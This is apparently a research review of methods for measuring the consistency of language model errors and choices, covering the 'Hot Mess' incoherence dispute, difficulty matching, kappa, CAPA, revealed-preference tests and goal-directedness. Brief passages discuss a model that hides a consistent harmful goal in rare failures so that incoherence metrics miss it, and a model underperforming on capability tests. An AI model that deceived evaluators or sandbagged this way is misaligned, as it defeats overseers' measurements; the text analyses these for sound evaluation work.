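Averaging a model's results and taking a majority vote both make the model more accurate and more consistent, but they move error-incoherence in opposite directions. Suppose a model passes a test 90% of the time, so that bias² is 0.01, variance is 0.09 and error-incoherence is 0.9. Averaging nine independent results cuts variance to 0.01, and error-incoherence falls to 0.5. Taking a majority vote of the nine instead raises the pass rate to 99.9%, so error-incoherence rises to 0.999.

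### The dispute over the word "incoherence"

In *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, RobertM argued that the paper used "incoherence" in a technical sense and then drew conclusions that depended on the word's ordinary meaning. Under the technical sense, a broken model that always gave the same output would count as perfectly coherent. RobertM also thought the abstract reported the results on scale selectively. It emphasized that larger models were more incoherent in several settings, although in most experiments coherence stayed the same or increased with size. For Gemma 3, error-incoherence fell with size in four of the five groups of questions and rose slightly in the hardest.

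Sohl-Dickstein replied that the balance of the results depends on how one weighs the experiments. The paper's main summary has three kinds of evidence on intelligence and incoherence. Two pointed clearly towards more incoherence, and one of those was the survey of people's impressions. The third, the comparison of Qwen3 models, was mixed, and it is the only one of the three that measures language models of different sizes.

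In the remaining experiment, Hägele and colleagues trained small models, with 47,000 to 5 million parameters, to imitate an optimizer, a procedure that moves step by step towards a target. The target here was the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function. Larger models reduced bias faster than variance, which the researchers interpret as learning the right objective before learning to pursue it reliably. RobertM objected that the smaller models missed the target because they lacked the ability to reach it, and that this is very different from having the wrong goal.

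The variance in this experiment also had a different source. The researchers set the temperature to 0, so a model would take the same path each time it began at the same point, and the variation must have come from the 4,096 different starting points. The results therefore show how a model's errors vary from one problem to another, but not whether it would repeat itself on the same problem.

RobertM's best example was a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001. Its error-incoherence would be almost 1, but RobertM saw no reason to conclude that it wouldn't coherently pursue harmful goals. If the second figure is bias², a model that passes a test 99.9% of the time has almost exactly these numbers. Sohl-Dickstein answered that such a model would be much less worrying than one with consistent errors, because any unintended goal it pursued would change from one attempt to the next.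 He also argued that deception, where a model secretly works towards its own goal, would show up as bias, because the model would keep causing the same unwanted outcome.

That is right for a model that works towards its goal on most attempts. Suppose instead a model behaves well in 999 of every 1,000 attempts and tries to bring about the same harmful outcome in the rest. On a pass-or-fail test of good behaviour, its error-incoherence is 0.999. It would get the same score if its rare failures had nothing in common, so a high score on such a test can't rule out a consistent goal behind them.

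Criticism of the paper led to some changes. One of the paper's authors agreed that the term "coherence" had caused confusion and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name for what they had studied. Sohl-Dickstein apologized for parts of the accompanying blog post, which he called sloppy. The revised post by Hägele and colleagues refers to "error incoherence" and describes its relationship with model intelligence as inconsistent. The revised claim about scale is much more modest than the 2023 hypothesis.

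Even the narrower name doesn't quite fit the log-loss version of the metric. Suppose a model answers a four-option question correctly 20 times out of 30. Its ten mistakes could all be the same wrong answer, or they could be spread over all three wrong options. The errors are more consistent in the first case, but the log-loss score is about 1.00 in both. The squared-error score is 0.67 in the first case and 0.78 in the second, but most of each score still comes from how often the model was right.

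## How can models be compared at equal difficulty, and what does the comparison show?

People with schizophrenia tend to score lower than other people on almost every mental task, so psychologists look for tasks on which patients do especially badly. Chapman and Chapman (1984) write in *This Week's Citation Classic* that contradictory results made them suspect that many of these special deficits were not real. They had argued in 1973 that a generally weaker group falls furthest behind on whichever task best separates good performers from poor ones. Such tasks tend to consist of moderately difficult items.

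Suppose patients' log-odds of answering correctly are 1 lower than a comparison group's on every task. If the comparison group gets 75% of the items right on a reasoning test, the patients get about 52%, a deficit of more than 22 points. If the comparison group gets 97% right on a memory test, the patients get about 92%, a deficit of about 5 points, although the underlying weakness is the same. A small language model that is slightly worse than a large one at arithmetic and much worse on a coherence test may likewise have no special problem with coherence.

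### Matching tasks and matching models

Chapman and Chapman estimated that this artifact made the results unclear in most of the several dozen such studies published each year. They advised researchers to match the two tasks on reliability, the shape of the score distribution, and the average, spread and shape of item difficulty. The matching should use only people without the disorder, because if patients were included, a real deficit on one task would make its items look harder. The researcher might then replace those items with easier ones and hide the deficit.

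Matching two tests on difficulty isn't enough to make them comparable, because vaguely worded items can make one depend more on luck. In 1978 the Chapmans proposed comparing tasks by true-score variance, the spread in people's scores that would remain if the test had no measurement error. *Limitations of true score variance to measure discriminating power* later used simulations to examine how well this measure reflects a test's power to tell people apart, which nobody had systematically checked.

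The same design would work for models. A researcher could choose a coherence test and an arithmetic test that separate a group of reference models equally well, then check whether a small model has a larger deficit on one than on the other. This would show whether coherence is a special weakness of the small model, but both tests would still be harder for it than for a large model. *Confidence in visual detection, familiarity and recollection judgments is preserved in schizophrenia* describes a human study in which three tasks were made about equally hard within each group, but patients performed worse than controls on at least two of them.

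To remove that difference, the researcher has to choose items so that the models themselves are equally accurate. This is a difficulty-matched comparison.

### A protocol for language models

The models compared should differ as little as possible except in size. *Consistency Without Alignment* (2026), a fixed-item study of Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, used one family with a common training recipe. It also ran every model at the same numerical precision, because a difference in precision could be mistaken for an effect of size.

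The researcher then runs a pilot, asking each model every question in a large pool many times and in both orders. For two-option questions, 75% correct is a sensible target because it is halfway between chance and a perfect score. The pool has to be much larger than the final test. In *Knowing the Rules, Applying the Rules* (2026), a benchmark on Bazi, a Chinese system of fortune-telling, all six models got the same 45% of the 2,492 questions right and another 8% wrong, so more than half of the questions couldn't separate the models.

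Choosing questions by their pilot results introduces regression to the mean. Suppose a strong model's true accuracy across the pool follows a beta distribution with parameters 9 and 1, which averages 90%, and a weak model's follows one with parameters 5 and 5, which averages 50%. A researcher asks each model every question 20 times and keeps, for each model, the questions it got right exactly 15 times. Some of the strong model's scores of 15 come from bad luck on questions it usually answers well, while some of the weak model's come from good luck. On fresh answers to the selected questions, the strong model will be right 80% of the time and the weak one 67%.

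The models would look matched in the pilot, but their average repeat agreement on fresh answers would be 69% and 57%. If the researcher collected 100 pilot answers per question and selected questions with 75 correct, the accuracies on fresh answers would be much closer, at 76% and 73%. The researcher can also adjust each question's pilot accuracy towards that model's average before selecting questions.

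Either way, the match needs checking on fresh answers. With 100 questions and 20 answers to each from each model, the 95% margin of error on the difference in accuracy is about 2.7 percentage points. Reducing it to one point would take about 14,400 answers per model. When accuracy is near 75%, a one-point mismatch changes repeat agreement by about one point, so small differences in agreement mean little unless the match has been checked on a very large number of answers.

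The researcher should then measure coherence on a third set of answers, because reusing the answers that passed the check would carry a match that was partly luck into the coherence scores. Counting the pairs of answers that agree is also better than putting the observed accuracy into the formula for repeat agreement. For a question with 15 of 20 answers correct, the formula gives 62.5%, but only 60.5% of the pairs agree. The formula is biased upwards because chance makes the observed split more uneven on average than the true one.

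### What equal accuracy leaves open

For two-option questions, averaging the formula for repeat agreement over a set with mean accuracy m gives

mean repeat agreement = 1 − 2m(1 − m) + 2Var(p),

where p is the probability of a correct answer and Var(p) is its variance from question to question. Matching fixes m but not Var(p). Two models can both be right 70% of the time, one because it has a 70% chance on every question and the other because it is always right on 70% of the questions and always wrong on the rest. The first has a mean repeat agreement of 58% and the second has 100%.

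Hägele and colleagues describe error-incoherence as comparable across error levels, but error-incoherence and repeat agreement are guaranteed to agree on which model is more consistent only when the models have equal error rates. In that case, for two-option questions and squared error, error-incoherence falls whenever repeat agreement rises. The two models above have error-incoherence of 0.7 and 0.

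Var(p) reflects the questions as well as the model. Almost any competent model would show agreement near 100% on a set made up of trivial questions and questions with wrong answer keys. Position habits can also raise Var(p), because a question asked in two orders counts as two questions here. A model that is right 100% of the time in one order and 50% in the other has a pooled accuracy of 75% and an average repeat agreement of 75%. Without the habit, the same accuracy would give an agreement of 62.5%.

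A strict researcher might remove this freedom by setting every question to p = 0.75. On two-option questions, repeat agreement is then 62.5% for every model, so it can't show any difference in coherence. With more than two options, repeat agreement can still vary. A model that is right 75% of the time on a four-option question has a repeat agreement of 62.5% if it always makes the same mistake, but 58.3% if its mistakes are spread evenly over the three wrong answers.

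When each question offers two options, the researcher needs a measure that relates different questions to each other, such as cycles. The researcher can choose three options so that the model picks the better of each neighbouring pair 75% of the time. If the model's choices follow the random utility model with equal noise on every option, it must pick the better of the outer pair about 91% of the time, and its cycle rate will be 10.7%. This holds for weak and strong models alike, because matching them at 75% has already cancelled the difference in noise. If the outer choice were 50/50, the cycle rate would be 31%.

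Cycles in a matched test therefore indicate whether the answers to different questions come from one underlying scale, although unequal noise can also change how often cycles occur. The researcher should leave the outer pair of each triple unmatched, because a chooser with equal noise can't have all three pairs at 75%. Selecting triples that do would mean selecting cases that break the random utility model.

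### Selecting items, climbing staircases and estimating difficulty

The pilot needs thousands of answers from each model. An adaptive staircase needs fewer because it changes the difficulty as answers come in. *Age-related decreases in global metacognition are independent of local metacognition*, a study of people's insight into their own performance, used a common version. Its memory task began with two items to remember, added one after two correct answers in a row, and removed one after each mistake. The difficulty settles where the chance of two correct answers in a row is one half. If p is the chance of one correct answer, then p² = ½ and p is about 71%.

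A staircase requires some feature that the researcher can vary to make questions gradually harder. For a language model, this could be the difference in population between two cities, or the sum of money that accompanies one of two outcomes. Many coherence tests have no such feature, so the researcher can only select items from a pool.

A staircase mixes easy and hard questions. *Measuring metacognitive performance* warns that this inflates measures of how well people's confidence tracks their accuracy, and that the inflation may differ between groups. For example, patients whose concentration fluctuates more may cause larger adjustments in difficulty. Repeat agreement has the same problem. If a model has a 71% chance of answering each question correctly, its agreement is 59%. If another model has a 95% chance on half its questions and a 47% chance on the rest, its accuracy is also 71%, but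 its agreement is 70%. Using the staircase only to find the right difficulty, then holding that difficulty fixed while collecting the answers that measure coherence, avoids this problem.

Item response theory estimates how hard each question is and how able each test-taker is from a table of right and wrong answers. A simple version for two-option questions is

P(correct) = ½ + ½ · 1 / (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty)).

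A model scores 75% on questions whose difficulty equals its ability. Once researchers have estimated the difficulty of each question, they can use a short test to place a new model on the scale and choose suitable questions for it.

Comparing models at equal difficulty works only if questions that are hard for one model are also hard for others. *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers* (2026) compared four models' right and wrong answers to the same questions and found correlations of 0.40 to 0.52 between pairs of models. This agreement is moderate, but the true difficulties may agree more closely, since single answers are partly luck. Difficulty estimates from one kind of test-taker can also become less useful for another. In *Scaling cross-situational word learning on children's naturalistic experiences* (2026), a word's difficulty for children became less closely linked to a model's accuracy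 on it as the model's training data grew, because the model's accuracy reached the ceiling.

The formula above also gives every test-taker a curve of the same steepness. If one model's accuracy falls more gradually as questions get harder, the formula won't fit it, and that difference may be the kind of inconsistency the researcher wants to find. It is safer to use item response theory to choose the questions and then check the match directly.

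### Few AI studies match on accuracy

AI researchers rarely do this kind of matching. None of the coherence studies described so far chose questions so that models of different sizes would be equally accurate.

*Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) compares models that happened to have similar accuracy at predicting, from a person's demographic details, which of two policy proposals that person would prefer. GPT-3.5 Turbo and Falcon 7B gave the same answer in both orders of the proposals on more than 70% of the pairs, and the other models did not. So models with similar accuracy can differ in consistency, at least in how sensitive they are to order. But the models are old, and the questions were not chosen to equalize their accuracy.

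The most thorough accuracy control concerns calibration, or how well a model's stated or measured confidence corresponds to its chance of being right. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Calibration Rankings Reverse*, point out that if two models are always 100% confident, the more accurate one gets a better calibration score even though both express confidence in the same way. They compared small and large versions of Qwen2.5, Llama 3.1 and GPT-OSS on five datasets, and controlled for accuracy in three ways:

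- keeping only questions that both models got right or both got wrong
- weighting one model's right and wrong answers until its accuracy equalled the other's
- having both models rate the same pool of candidate answers

Controlling for accuracy reversed the ranking of the small and large model in 0 to 53% of comparisons, depending on the measure and method. In comparisons that also included models with and without reasoning, reversals were generally much less common when the two models' original accuracies were within ten points. Some reversals may be due to chance, but the median reversal held in 92% of resamples.

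The first method kept a median of 78% of the questions and never less than 55%. It would not work for coherence without changes, because it matches single answers and not the probabilities behind them. Suppose a weak model is right 60% of the time on every question and a strong one 95% of the time. Both are right on 57% of the questions and both are wrong on 2%. Keeping only those questions gives the models the same recorded accuracy, about 97%. But if asked the same questions again, they would still be right 60% and 95% of the time. Their repeat agreement would be 52% and 90.5%, so the matching would not have equalized what matters for coherence.

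The weighting method keeps every question. If a strong model is right 80% of the time and a weak one 60%, each of the strong model's correct answers gets a weight of 0.75 and each wrong one a weight of 2, which brings its weighted accuracy down to 60%. Yang and colleagues recommend this method as the default, but it relies on the assumption that the strong model would be just as confident in its right answers, and in its wrong ones, if it actually scored 60%. Harder questions might change its confidence, and the only way to find out is to ask them.

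Research on people suggests that it is worth equating task performance before comparing groups. *Digital Assessment of Metacognition Across the Psychosis Continuum* describes a 2021 meta-analysis that found people with schizophrenia had poorer insight into their own accuracy. This deficit was exaggerated in studies that had not equated task performance.

### Preferences without right answers

When questions have no right answer, researchers can't match models on accuracy. One option is to test whether each model understands the outcomes it is choosing between. For example, a researcher could ask whether a new mortgage would probably cost more or less if the Federal Reserve raised interest rates, before asking whether the model would prefer that it raise them. Keeping only the outcomes that every model understands makes confusion a less likely explanation for inconsistent choices. It doesn't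 make the choices equally difficult, because one model may still be much closer to indifference than another.

Another option is to use choices in which one alternative is plainly better, such as a portfolio with a higher return and lower risk. These questions are often too easy; models scored at or near the ceiling on Buchanan and Foster's portfolios and Ajayi and colleagues' ladders.

Matching models by score doesn't equate difficulty if the scores are at the ceiling. If a model picks the better option 20 times out of 20, its preference gap could plausibly be any size above about 1.1 times its noise. Making the better option's advantage smaller may not lower the scores, since a model that can compare digits can still identify $1,001 as more than $1,000. Hiding the advantage behind a calculation would lower them, but it would match the models on arithmetic rather than on preference gap.

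The most promising substitute is the indifference point, where a model is equally likely to choose either option. Buchanan and Foster looked for these points when testing whether preferences change smoothly. They took three portfolios that a model ranked in the order a, b, c, blended c into a in steps, and had the model choose between each blend and b. Every model passed the test by favouring the blend at some steps and b at others, which means an indifference point lies in between. A researcher could start from that point and improve one portfolio until the model chose it 75% of the time.

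Graham and colleagues cite a study in which GPT-4o chose the neutral option in every comparison that offered one. Offering a neutral option in the pilot would help identify models that are indifferent over a wide range of options.

The size of the improvement a model needs is informative in itself. Vision researchers similarly plot performance against the strength of a stimulus, and *Windows to the soul* notes that a shallow curve can indicate inconsistent performance. For portfolios, the published values of κ, the strength of a model's response to value, are enough for a rough calculation. This table gives each model's repeat agreement when one portfolio is better by the equivalent of three percentage points of return, then the advantage at which the model would choose the better portfolio 75% of the time:

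| Model | κ | Repeat agreement at a 3-point advantage | Advantage needed for 75% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.039 | 50.2% | 28 points |
| Ministral 3 8B | 0.098 | 51.1% | 11 points |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.162 | 52.8% | 6.8 points |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.311 | 59.5% | 3.5 points |
| Qwen 3 14B | 0.632 | 77.3% | 1.7 points |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.482 | 97.7% | 0.7 points |

At the advantage in the last column, every model has a repeat agreement of 62.5%. Larger Llama and Qwen models need a smaller advantage than smaller ones in the same family, but the advantage needed by the three 8-billion-parameter models differs by up to a factor of eight, so size is a poor guide across families. The 8-billion-parameter Llama model would also be hard to match in practice, because the returns in the study run only from 2% to 18%.

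The calculation assumes a temperature of 1 and removes the effect of position, which strongly influences choices between options the model values almost equally. When two portfolios are identical, Gemma almost always picks the same label. A rough calculation from its published score suggests that position affects its choices more than a five-percentage-point difference in return would, if the habit is as strong when the portfolios differ. A user who asks in only one order would see much less sensitivity to a 0.7-point advantage than the table suggests.

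Buchanan and Foster gave every model the same questions to keep the models comparable. They note that a second round of questions near each model's own indifference point would estimate its preferences more efficiently. The models would then answer different questions, which does less harm to a comparison of κ than to a comparison of raw agreement. If the assumed form of the preferences is right, κ is in the same units whichever questions the models answer.

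They also checked their method on models with known preferences. They trained three copies of the smaller Llama model with the same low risk aversion but κ values of 1, 2 and 4, and estimated κ as 1.001, 2.003 and 3.991. All three copies scored 100% on transitivity despite the fourfold difference in κ.

Another of their measures favours models that respond weakly. It checks whether adding a third portfolio that is worse than the other two changes the odds between them, with 1 meaning no change. The three copies scored 0.948, 0.857 and 0.496. Part of this fall occurs because the measure uses log-odds, which change more for the same disturbance in relative value when κ is larger. If the extra portfolio had disturbed the values equally in all three copies, the scores would have been roughly 0.95, 0.90 and 0.80. Among the original models, the smaller Llama has the lowest κ and the best score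 (0.920), while Gemma has the highest κ and the worst score (0.122). To compare coherence with this measure, researchers should first divide the change in log-odds by κ.

### Does matching create new problems?

If each model gets its own questions, they may differ in more than difficulty. For example, a strong model might get questions comparing obscure towns while a weak one gets questions comparing capital cities. Researchers can reduce this problem by using the same topics and wording for every model and by repeating the comparison with several independently chosen sets of questions.

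Giving both models the same questions doesn't fully solve the problem. If a strong and a weak model are both right 75% of the time on a question, that question is unusually hard for the strong model or unusually easy for the weak one. Such questions may concern odd topics or have misleading wording. *Knowing the Rules, Applying the Rules* similarly warns that choosing questions by model performance can change the mix of difficulty. Comparing each model with the next size up should help, since models of similar ability will both reach the target accuracy on a larger number of ordinary questions.

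*When Models Defer to Wrong Answers* rated each question's difficulty for a model by how many of the other three models got it right. This avoids using a model's own lucky or unlucky answers to classify the questions, so it reduces regression to the mean. But a strong model will still tend to be more accurate than a weak one on questions with the same rating, so the match is only approximate.

A more serious objection is that matching may remove a real effect of capability. In the earlier example of two models with noise of 1 and 2, the researcher would need gaps of 0.67 and 1.35 to bring both to 75%. Their repeat agreement would then be equal, even though one model is twice as noisy as the other. It would be wrong to conclude that they are equally coherent, because the choice of gaps cancelled the difference in noise.

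Researchers can answer this objection by publishing the gaps along with the matched scores. When the gap has natural units, such as money or lives saved, readers can still see the twofold difference. Factual questions may have no such units, but researchers can at least report each model's accuracy on the whole pool of questions before selection.

How coherent a model is in use is a separate question from how coherent it is at a given error rate. To answer the first, researchers should test every model on a representative sample of users' questions. If a larger model is more consistent because those questions are easier for it, users still benefit, so there is no reason to remove that advantage. Researchers need to match difficulty only for the second question, which matters to someone who wants to know whether a model's mistakes repeat, or whether its choices fit one scale, after accounting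 for differences in accuracy.

The second question can also matter in practice, because people may give harder work to better models. A company that replaces a small model with a larger one to answer the same customer queries needs the fixed-item result. If it then gives the larger model harder queries until mistakes are as common as before, the matched result may be a better guide to how consistent the answers will be.

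## Can statistics correct for difficulty when the items cannot be matched?

Matching items requires a large pool of questions and thousands of new answers, and someone re-reading a published study usually has neither. They can instead adjust the scores, using methods from vision research, economics and psychology that compare a score with what chance, or the test-taker's own ability, would predict. These methods work reasonably well in the middle of a scale but become unreliable or uninformative near its ends, where ceiling and floor effects occur.

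### Agreement beyond what accuracy predicts

Suppose two models each get 95% of questions right and their mistakes are unrelated. *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026), a study of vision models, calculates that they will be both right or both wrong on 90.5% of questions. High agreement may therefore reflect little more than high accuracy.

Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, dealt with this problem when they compared image-recognition networks with people. They adapted Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement that has nothing to do with Buchanan and Foster's κ. If two choosers have accuracies p₁ and p₂, then

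expected agreement = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)

kappa = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

Agreement here means that both are right or both are wrong. Kappa is 0 if their mistakes are unrelated and 1 if they always fail on the same questions. Geirhos and colleagues called this measure error consistency and found that the networks' mistakes resembled one another much more than they resembled people's.

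To study one model's coherence, a researcher can compare two of its own runs. If p is the model's chance of being right on a question and m is its average accuracy, the formulas for a pass-or-fail test simplify to

kappa = Var(p) / (m(1 − m))

error-incoherence = m × (1 − kappa).

The earlier models that pass 50% and 99% of the time have very different error-incoherence. But if each model's pass rate is the same on every test, both have a kappa of 0, because neither is more likely to fail a test it has failed before than any other test.

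Removing the effect of accuracy doesn't remove the effect of difficulty, though. Take the earlier strong and weak models, with noise of 1 and 2, and count the more valued option as correct. This table gives their scores on two lists, each split evenly between two kinds of question:

| List | Repeat agreement, strong | Repeat agreement, weak | Kappa, strong | Kappa, weak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very easy and moderate | 93.8% | 82.3% | 0.03 | 0.13 |
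| Moderate and very hard | 68.9% | 57.5% | 0.20 | 0.07 |

Although the weak model is twice as noisy on both lists, it has the higher kappa on one, and the strong model has the higher kappa on the other. Kappa depends on how much a model's accuracy varies between questions. On the easier list, the strong model does well on every question, so its few mistakes are spread more evenly. A difference in kappa between two models may therefore come from the list of questions.

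### Why kappa is unstable near 100%

Suppose a model makes two mistakes in each of two runs of 100 questions. If it misses the same two questions both times, kappa is 1. If the runs share only one mistake, kappa is 0.49, and if they share none, it is −0.02. Raw agreement falls only from 100% to 98% to 96%. At 75% accuracy, one more shared mistake would raise kappa by about 0.05 instead of 0.5.

Klein, Meven and colleagues (2025) explain in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* that if one run has no mistakes, kappa is 0 whatever the accuracy of the other run. If neither has any, kappa is undefined because the formula divides zero by zero. In their simulations, 95% confidence intervals for kappa were still about 0.2 wide with 400 questions, and they were especially wide near the floor and ceiling. With few questions, estimates near the floor and ceiling also tended to be too low.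 They recommend resampling the questions many times to estimate how uncertain a given kappa is.

A difference in accuracy also causes a problem when a researcher uses kappa to compare two models with each other. If one is right 60% of the time and the other 95%, they must disagree on at least 35% of the questions, so kappa can't exceed 0.15. Klein and colleagues conclude that kappa is easy to interpret only when the accuracies are well matched. It therefore doesn't help much when matching is impossible.

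Preference tests have no accuracy score, but a researcher can calculate expected agreement from how often a model gives each answer. If the order of the options is random, a model without a position habit picks "A" about half the time. Expected agreement is then 50%, and kappa is twice the repeat agreement minus one. This correction puts the floor at 0 but does not account for how close the options are in value.

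The correction can even mislead when one answer is much more common than the others. *Semiotic Relations and Proof Methods* (2026) had three language models label the structure of arguments, three times each. Each model repeated its own label 81 to 89% of the time. Raw agreement was highest in legal and everyday texts, where one label dominated, but the high agreement expected by chance lowered the corrected score. Someone who looked only at the corrected score would have thought the labels were least reliable in these texts.

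### Do the wrong answers match?

Error consistency counts two different wrong answers as agreement. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, changed this in a measure called CAPA. Observed agreement is the probability that two models pick the same option, calculated from the probabilities they give to all the options. For questions with k options, on which the models give the right answer average probabilities of m₁ and m₂,

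expected agreement = m₁m₂ + (1 − m₁)(1 − m₂) / (k − 1).

The rest of the formula is the same as for kappa.

CAPA can also compare a model with itself, and observed agreement is then repeat agreement. For the earlier model that is right 75% of the time on four-option questions, CAPA is 0 if its mistakes are spread evenly over the wrong options and 0.10 if it always makes the same mistake on a given question. Ordinary error consistency is 0 in both cases.

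At 99% accuracy, a model that always makes the same mistake has a CAPA of only 0.003, because its mistakes are so rare that they hardly affect the score.

Goel and colleagues used CAPA to compare different models. They divided 130 models into five groups by accuracy and found that more accurate models made more similar mistakes. This is evidence that capable models share blind spots, but it doesn't show whether any one model repeats its own mistakes.

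*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) takes a more direct approach, measuring how often two models choose the same wrong option when both are wrong. It also found more agreement among more accurate models. Applied to repeated answers from one model, this measure would give 100% for the model that always makes the same mistake and 33% for the one that spreads its mistakes evenly, whatever their accuracy.

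A strong model may make too few mistakes to compare. With 100 questions and 20 answers to each, there are 19,000 pairs of answers to the same question. Both answers would be wrong in about 1,190 of those pairs if accuracy were 75% on every question, but in only about two if it were 99%. The questions a strong model gets wrong are also more likely to have faulty answer keys, which would make its mistakes look consistent.

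### How often would random choices pass?

Economists test whether a shopper's choices are consistent by changing prices and budgets. Suppose apples cost $1 and bananas $2, and a shopper with $12 buys two apples and five bananas. The prices then swap, and the shopper buys five apples and two bananas. Each time, the shopper spent $12 when the other basket cost $9, so the two purchases imply opposite preferences.

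The generalized axiom of revealed preference, or GARP, rules out such contradictions. According to *Does Anxiety Improve Economic Decision-Making?* (2026), if choices reveal that one bundle is preferred to another, they must not also directly reveal a strict preference for the other. Choices can satisfy GARP and still be bad. The same paper describes purchases that satisfy it although the buyer could clearly have saved money by buying the bigger bundle when prices were lower.

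Researchers usually report the size of a violation as well. *Decision Making under Uncertainty* (2019) defines the most common score, the critical cost efficiency index (CCEI), as the largest fraction by which one can multiply every budget so that no contradiction remains. The shopper's CCEI is 9/12, or 0.75, and a shopper without contradictions scores 1.

*The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT* (2023) applied this test to GPT, giving it 25 budget decisions in each of several domains and calculating a CCEI for each domain. GPT's choices were largely consistent, and it scored higher than the human participants.

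Interpreting such a result requires knowing how random choices would score. Bronars proposed in 1987 that researchers simulate random choices from the same budgets and measure the test's power as the share of simulated sets of choices that violate the axiom.

The fruit example can be calculated without a simulation. Suppose a shopper always spends the whole $12 but splits it at random between apples and bananas. The two choices contradict each other only if the shopper buys fewer than four of the cheaper fruit both times. The chance of buying that few is one-third each time, so random choices pass 8/9, or 89%, of the time. Their average CCEI is 0.98, which would look excellent to someone who didn't know that random choices can achieve it.

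With 25 decisions, 13 at one set of prices and 12 at the other, random choices pass only 1.3% of the time and their average CCEI falls to 0.66. But if only the budget changed and never the relative prices, random choices would always pass, however many decisions there were. So the right benchmark for GPT's 25 decisions depends on the prices it faced.

Selten's 1991 measure of predictive success is the share of observed outcomes that fit a theory minus the share of all possible outcomes that the theory allows. Beatty and Crawford applied it to revealed-preference tests in 2011. If 95% of a group of models passed, their score would be 0.06 on the two-decision test and 0.94 on the 25-decision test. A score near 0 means the models did little better than random choices would.

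This correction deals with tests that are too easy to pass, but it can't distinguish between two models that both pass. Suppose a strong and a weak model both aim to spend half their money on each fruit, which means buying six of the cheaper one. The number they buy varies around six, with a standard deviation of 0.5 for the strong model and 1 for the weak one. Random choices nearly always fail the 25-decision test, while the strong model practically always passes and the weak one passes 94% of the time. The two models' predictive success is 0.99 and 0.92, so doubling the noise makes little difference to the score.

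Random choice may also be the wrong benchmark if a model follows a simple habit. A model that spends everything on apples has a perfect CCEI even if it ignores the prices. If it spends everything on whichever fruit comes first, and the more expensive fruit always comes first, its CCEI is 0.5, the lowest possible at these prices.

*More Accurate, Less Human* raises the same issue with a task that asks which of three objects is the odd one out. Random guessing would match people's usual choice a third of the time, but always picking the first object would match it 39% of the time. Several small models scored at about this higher rate. Researchers who use budget choices could likewise simulate common habits as well as random choice, and vary the order of the goods.

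### Comparing a model with its own abilities

Chance is a low standard for a capable model. Researchers who study confidence use a higher standard, based on each participant's performance on the task itself.

Suppose someone judges whether statements are true, and answers "true" for 84% of the true statements and 16% of the false ones. These percentages correspond to points one standard deviation above and below the mean of a bell curve, so the person's sensitivity, written d′ (d-prime), is 1 − (−1) = 2. The person also rates their confidence in each answer. Meta-d′ is the sensitivity at which someone with ideal insight into their own accuracy would produce the same pattern of confidence ratings. If meta-d′ is 1, the ratio meta-d′/d′ is 0.5, meaning that the person's confidence reflects only half the sensitivity they showed in the task.

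The ratio of meta-d′ to d′ allows a fairer comparison of people with different abilities. Someone with a d′ of 1 and a meta-d′ of 0.8 has a ratio of 0.8, which can be higher than that of a more able person whose confidence is more informative in absolute terms. Near the floor, the ratio becomes unstable. If d′ is 0.1, increasing meta-d′ from 0.1 to 0.2 doubles the ratio from 1 to 2. Near the ceiling, there are too few mistakes to show whether confidence drops when the person is wrong.

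Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, applied similar reasoning to whether models make full use of their abilities. They define

goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (predicted result − random result).

The predicted result is what a model would achieve if it used its measured abilities fully. In one task, a model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks, using noisy measurements of each block's height. Everitt and colleagues measured how accurately the model could estimate a single block's height, then simulated choosing blocks with errors of that size.

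With five blocks between 5 and 10 cm high, a random tower averages 15 cm and the best possible one averages 17.5 cm. Suppose a strong model's towers should average 17.4 cm, given how well it measures blocks, but they average 16.8 cm. Its goal-directedness is its actual gain over a random tower divided by its predicted gain, which is 1.8/2.4, or 0.75. A weaker model whose predicted and actual averages are both 16.5 cm scores 1, even though its towers are shorter.

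Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, including GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Most fell short of their predicted results in some tasks, often because they measured blocks fewer times when measuring was only part of the task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once and noted that it should probably take more measurements, but took none. GPT-4 and GPT-4o were nearly perfect at building a specified arrangement, but no better than other models when they also had to plan it. Ability and goal-directedness were not strongly related, though the study covered only eight models, which are now old.

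The method assumes that the separate tests measure what a model can do. If a model also puts less than full effort into those tests, the prediction is too low and the model's goal-directedness looks too high. The researchers also excluded runs that a model didn't finish in a reasonable number of steps. Smaller models had more of these runs, so excluding them may have raised those models' scores.

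The formula has the same weaknesses at the extremes as the confidence ratio. If a model measures so badly that its predicted tower is 15.1 cm, an error of 0.1 cm in its average result changes its score by a whole point. If a task is easy enough for every model to do perfectly, they all score 1. Several models reached full goal-directedness on a task of arranging blocks into two equal towers, but fell short on other tasks. Everitt and colleagues say the most informative tasks are those a model can solve only by using its full abilities.

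A coherence test could use the same design. For the earlier choice between $90,000 and 487 times 213 dollars, suppose a model correctly judges that the product is above 90,000 in 80% of attempts when that is the only question. If it firmly prefers more money, it should choose the product about 80% of the time, and two attempts should agree about 68% of the time. If it does, its arithmetic errors are enough to explain its inconsistency. If it chooses the product only 65% of the time, something else is making it less consistent, and its score on Everitt and colleagues' formula is (65 − 50)/(80 − 50), or 0.5.

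This would address the objection that weak models merely fail to understand the options. It works best when a researcher can separately test the skills a choice requires, but those skills are much harder to identify when a model is choosing between two charities. In such cases a researcher can still predict one kind of consistency from another. Chawla and colleagues did this when they compared models' violations with those that a single noisy ranking would produce.

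### Leaving out the models near the ceiling

A simpler check is to remove the highest-scoring models and see whether the result still holds. Enevoldsen, Herchert and colleagues (2026) did this in *Multilingual GSM-Symbolic*, a study of accuracy, not coherence. They gave models school maths problems in 15 languages, using 100 problem templates with 20 versions of each. Larger models did better and had a smaller accuracy gap between languages with a lot of text on the web and languages with little.

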